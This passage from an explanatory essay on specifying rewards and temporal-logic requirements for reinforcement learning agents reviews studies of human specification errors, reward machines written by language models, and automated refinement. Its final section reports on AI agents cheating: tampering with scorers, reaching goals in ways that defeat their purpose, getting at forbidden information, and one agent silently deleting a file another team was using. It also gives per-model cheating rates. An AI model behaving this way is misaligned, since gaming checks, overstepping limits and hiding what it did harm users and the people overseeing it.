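| Below about 110 | Fast road |
| About 110 to 9,000 | Slow road |
| Above about 9,000 | Staying parked |

If both roads were ten times safer, the two limits on w would be about ten times higher. The designer therefore has to know the crash rates before she can choose w, and she may be training the car partly because nobody knows them. A penalty that is right for a skilled driver can also stop a beginner from learning. An agent that still crashes on half its trips along the slow road does worse on average by driving than by staying parked whenever w is above 0.9, so every penalty in the useful range at first teaches it to stay parked.

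Roy proposes constrained reinforcement learning for such requirements. The designer marks the unwanted event and limits how often it may happen, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training. She still has to choose the limit, but "at most one crash in 5,000 trips" describes what she wants more closely than "w = 2,000" does.

A temporal logic formula lets the designer avoid choosing a number to weigh speed against safety, but only because it gives speed no weight, which the designer may not want. If the goal is to deliver the parcel and never crash, the slow road succeeds with probability 0.9999 and the fast one with probability 0.999, so the car takes the slow road. It would also take a road a hundred times slower to avoid one crash in a million trips. A Markov reward of 1 for each trip without a crash, on either road, has exactly the same effect.

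### Reading and writing temporal logic

Designers can also know what they want and still write the wrong formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL) in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They first asked 90 students to write and answer translation questions, then used the most revealing questions in three further rounds. Most questions described a panel with red, green and blue lights, but the last round used a toy locomotive.

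| Participants | Errors in translating LTL into English | Errors in translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and a designer has to write them. The study's error rates are probably higher than everyday ones, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble and participants had no tool to check what their formulas meant.

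Greenman and colleagues labelled each wrong formula by type, sometimes with more than one label. Adding up the labels from the three rounds gives 206:

| Problem with the formula | Labels |
|---|---|
| An "always" is missing or shouldn't be there | 64 |
| The formula leaves out some other constraint | 42 |
| A temporal operator is wrong or superfluous | 25 |
| The formula is right for a different reading of the English | 19 |
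| A condition applies at the wrong time | 17 |
| A proposition or a connective such as "and" is wrong | 17 |
| An "eventually" is missing or shouldn't be there | 13 |
| Other or unclear | 9 |

Only the 19 formulas that express a different reading clearly result from unclear intent. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the blue light must be on at some point, or that it must be off now and come on later. The 57 students wrote 18 of these formulas. Greenman and colleagues then reworded some questions, and only one more appeared in the later rounds. Clearer English probably helped, while the logic stayed the same.

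Most of the other labels describe mistakes in using the language, but some fall between language mistakes and omissions. People often leave "always" unsaid in everyday English, so a person may understand "if red is on, blue is on" as a standing rule and still write a formula about the present moment. Some students also assumed that a light keeps its state unless the formula mentions a change. They left out something they thought was obvious, which is also how designers forget requirements.

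Readers made a different mistake with "until". About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud believed "p until q" could be true even if q never happens. In the earlier example, a household robot must stay out of the room until the stove is off. Many of these students would have missed that the formula also requires the stove to go off at some point.

The study gave participants the requirement in English, so it can't show how often designers forget one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) came closer to that question by asking people to find gaps in finished specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for numerical measurements. The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification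 would win and, if not, whether no plan could satisfy it or some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

Participants judged 30 specifications each and got 45 percent right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored 50 percent on average. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

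Unfamiliar symbols can't explain most of these errors. Participants did not answer significantly better when specifications were written in English or shown as decision trees than when they were written as formulas. People with more knowledge of formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 participants familiar with these methods were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

A specification that allows a losing plan is missing something, so the study suggests that people are bad at noticing omissions, even when they can read the rules in their own language. This also weakens a common argument for temporal logic, which is that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

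They recommend showing people examples of behaviour alongside the rules. The robot that sets a table in a way that might be wrong and asks its teacher to judge the result already does something similar. Neither study asked people to write or check Markov rewards for the same tasks, so the results don't show which language leads to more mistakes.

### Reward machines written by language models

Mistakes in using the formal language matter less if the designer can write in English and have a language model produce the formal specification. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description and a picture of each task. It wrote a reward machine, Python code for the labelling function and an English instruction for each machine state. A second model criticised the result over several rounds, and a person could take over as critic.

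On three long grid puzzles with keys and locked doors, agents that used the machines earned nearly perfect rewards, while the comparison agents made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent that used them learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. Each result is an average over three runs.

But these experiments don't test whether the model understood what the designer wanted. The environment's own reward already defined success, and the agent received the machine's rewards on top of it as guidance towards that goal.

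The cases where a person had to step in are more informative:

| Task | Problem with the generated machine | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | It ignored the possibility of dropping the key | A person asked for a transition back to the earlier state |
| Find a key hidden in a side room | It gave too few intermediate rewards | A person suggested rewarding new rooms or doors |
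| Several robot arm tasks | Its reward values could lead the robot to grasp an object and then leave it there | A person changed the values |

A reward machine could express the solution in every case. The errors arose because the model left out an event, provided too little help or set the wrong numbers. The size of the rewards caused the same problem for the robot arm as for the delivery car, even though the arm's reward was now an automaton.

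In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of the translation directly. They gave Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, ten attempts at each of 12 instructions, such as "Open both the drawer and the window". The model first chose the propositions and then wrote the machine, which matched an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six machines were malformed, for example with conflicting transitions from the same state. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were correct.

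The prompt made a large difference. In those 120 attempts, the model wrote a small machine for each independent part of the task, and a program combined them. When the prompt asked for one machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 were correct. The model failed every time on three tasks whose steps could be done in several orders, such as opening the drawer and the window.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also trained agents to carry out the instructions, with a vision-language model as the labelling function. The agents succeeded in 53 to 100 percent of episodes, depending on the task. The training used machines written by experts, so these figures don't measure the translation. The lowest rate, 53 percent, was for a robot that had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. With perfect labels the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time, so the main obstacle was recognising what had happened.

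None of the 12 instructions was vague, and the prompts filled in much of what the instructions left unsaid. One prompt specified that a drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened. Another described a room with three balls and three boxes, where picking up an object removes it. It specified that if a task gives a strict order, picking up anything other than the next expected object should count as a failure. So an agent told to pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box fails if it also picks up a ball, even though the instruction doesn't mention balls. The researchers chose this rule, which some people would want and others wouldn't.

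So the 95 percent accuracy applies to instructions with one agreed meaning. A vague instruction has no single correct machine to check the output against, and a model that must return one machine has to pick a reading. It may pick one without identifying the alternatives, since Hwang and colleagues' language model usually produced only one reading of a vague instruction. Better translation would remove many of the mistakes that Greenman and colleagues found, but it could also make a wrong guess about intent look like a finished specification.

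### Refinement without the designer

Another approach is to correct the specification after the agent fails. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which does this without further input from the user. The designer writes the task as stages, such as reaching one region and then another while avoiding danger. AutoSpec turns the stages into a graph, and a learning algorithm trains a policy for each connection. If a policy's success rate falls below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec uses data from its attempts to try four kinds of change in turn. It can redraw the goal or danger regions, add a waypoint, restrict where a stage begins, or add a detour through another region.

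Ambadkar and colleagues tested the changes separately in small buildings:

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Remove that part | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route has a risky passage | Forbid the area around the failures | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn at once | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting positions lead nowhere | Keep only the promising ones | 40% | 80% |

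In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20 to about 60 percent, and the average running time grew from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it couldn't refine several stages that never succeeded when the learning algorithm spread its exploration over all the stages at once.

Leaving out bad starting positions produces a real gain in the middle of a task, because the agent can aim for the promising part of a region before it begins the next stage. At the very beginning, the agent doesn't choose where it starts, so leaving out the bad positions raises the success rate without making the agent any better at starting from them.

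AutoSpec formally guarantees that every history that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. This keeps the refinement within what the designer wrote, but it doesn't bring the agent closer to what she meant. Suppose she tells a robot to put a cup on the table and means the half nearest to her. If the robot has only ever reached the far half, AutoSpec may shrink the goal to that half. Every history that satisfies the new specification then puts the cup on the table, but in the half she didn't want.

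AutoSpec can also recover a forgotten requirement only by luck. If the designer doesn't mention the office decorations, breaking them doesn't make the delivery fail, so the agent's failures don't reveal the missing rule. If she writes a rule that is too strict, AutoSpec can't relax it, because the guarantee allows only narrower specifications. Ambadkar and colleagues use "under-specified" to mean too coarse to learn from, and refinement works well for that problem, but a specification with two possible meanings needs evidence from the person who wrote it.

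### Language models as a test case

Language models allow a rough test of how much expressiveness matters, because their state can include the whole text so far. Suppose the reward is 0 for every word until the response ends, and then equals a grader's score for the whole response. That score may depend on anything in the text, including the order in which things appear. The reward is still Markov, since the final state contains the full history, so designers don't need a reward machine to express a rule about order. If inexpressible tasks caused most reward failures, language models should rarely exploit gaps in their tasks.

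Some AI agents often cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

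| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report this. A rule against deleting files in use concerns a single step, so even the simplest Markov reward could penalise breaking it.

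The results show that a state containing the full history isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. They also make it unlikely that the wide gap between models comes from differences in what their rewards could express, since every developer could have used a score over the whole text. But Gray Swan tests finished models, so we can't tell from the cheating rates which rewards the developers used in training or which of those rewards had gaps. There is some evidence linking misbehavior to training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

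Agents can cheat by taking advantage of what the designer left unsaid, but they can also break rules the designer stated. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that solved test problems by finding information they weren't meant to have, which exploits a gap between the task as scored and the task as intended. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, also counts explicitly prohibited actions as cheating. A model may learn to break a stated rule if its training reward depends on a scorer that doesn't check the rule.

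The test provides little evidence about robots whose state omits the past. A robot that sees only its location still can't learn the coffee errand, however carefully the designer thinks it through. The test also leaves out goals that no score over histories can express, such as a fair lottery between two people.

Even for a language model, the transcript may not contain every fact that matters. If an agent deletes a file without checking whether another team is using it, the deletion can be harmless in one case and ruin a project in another, even though the transcripts are identical. Any formula that uses only the transcript gives both cases the same score, so the scorer also has to check the other team's files.
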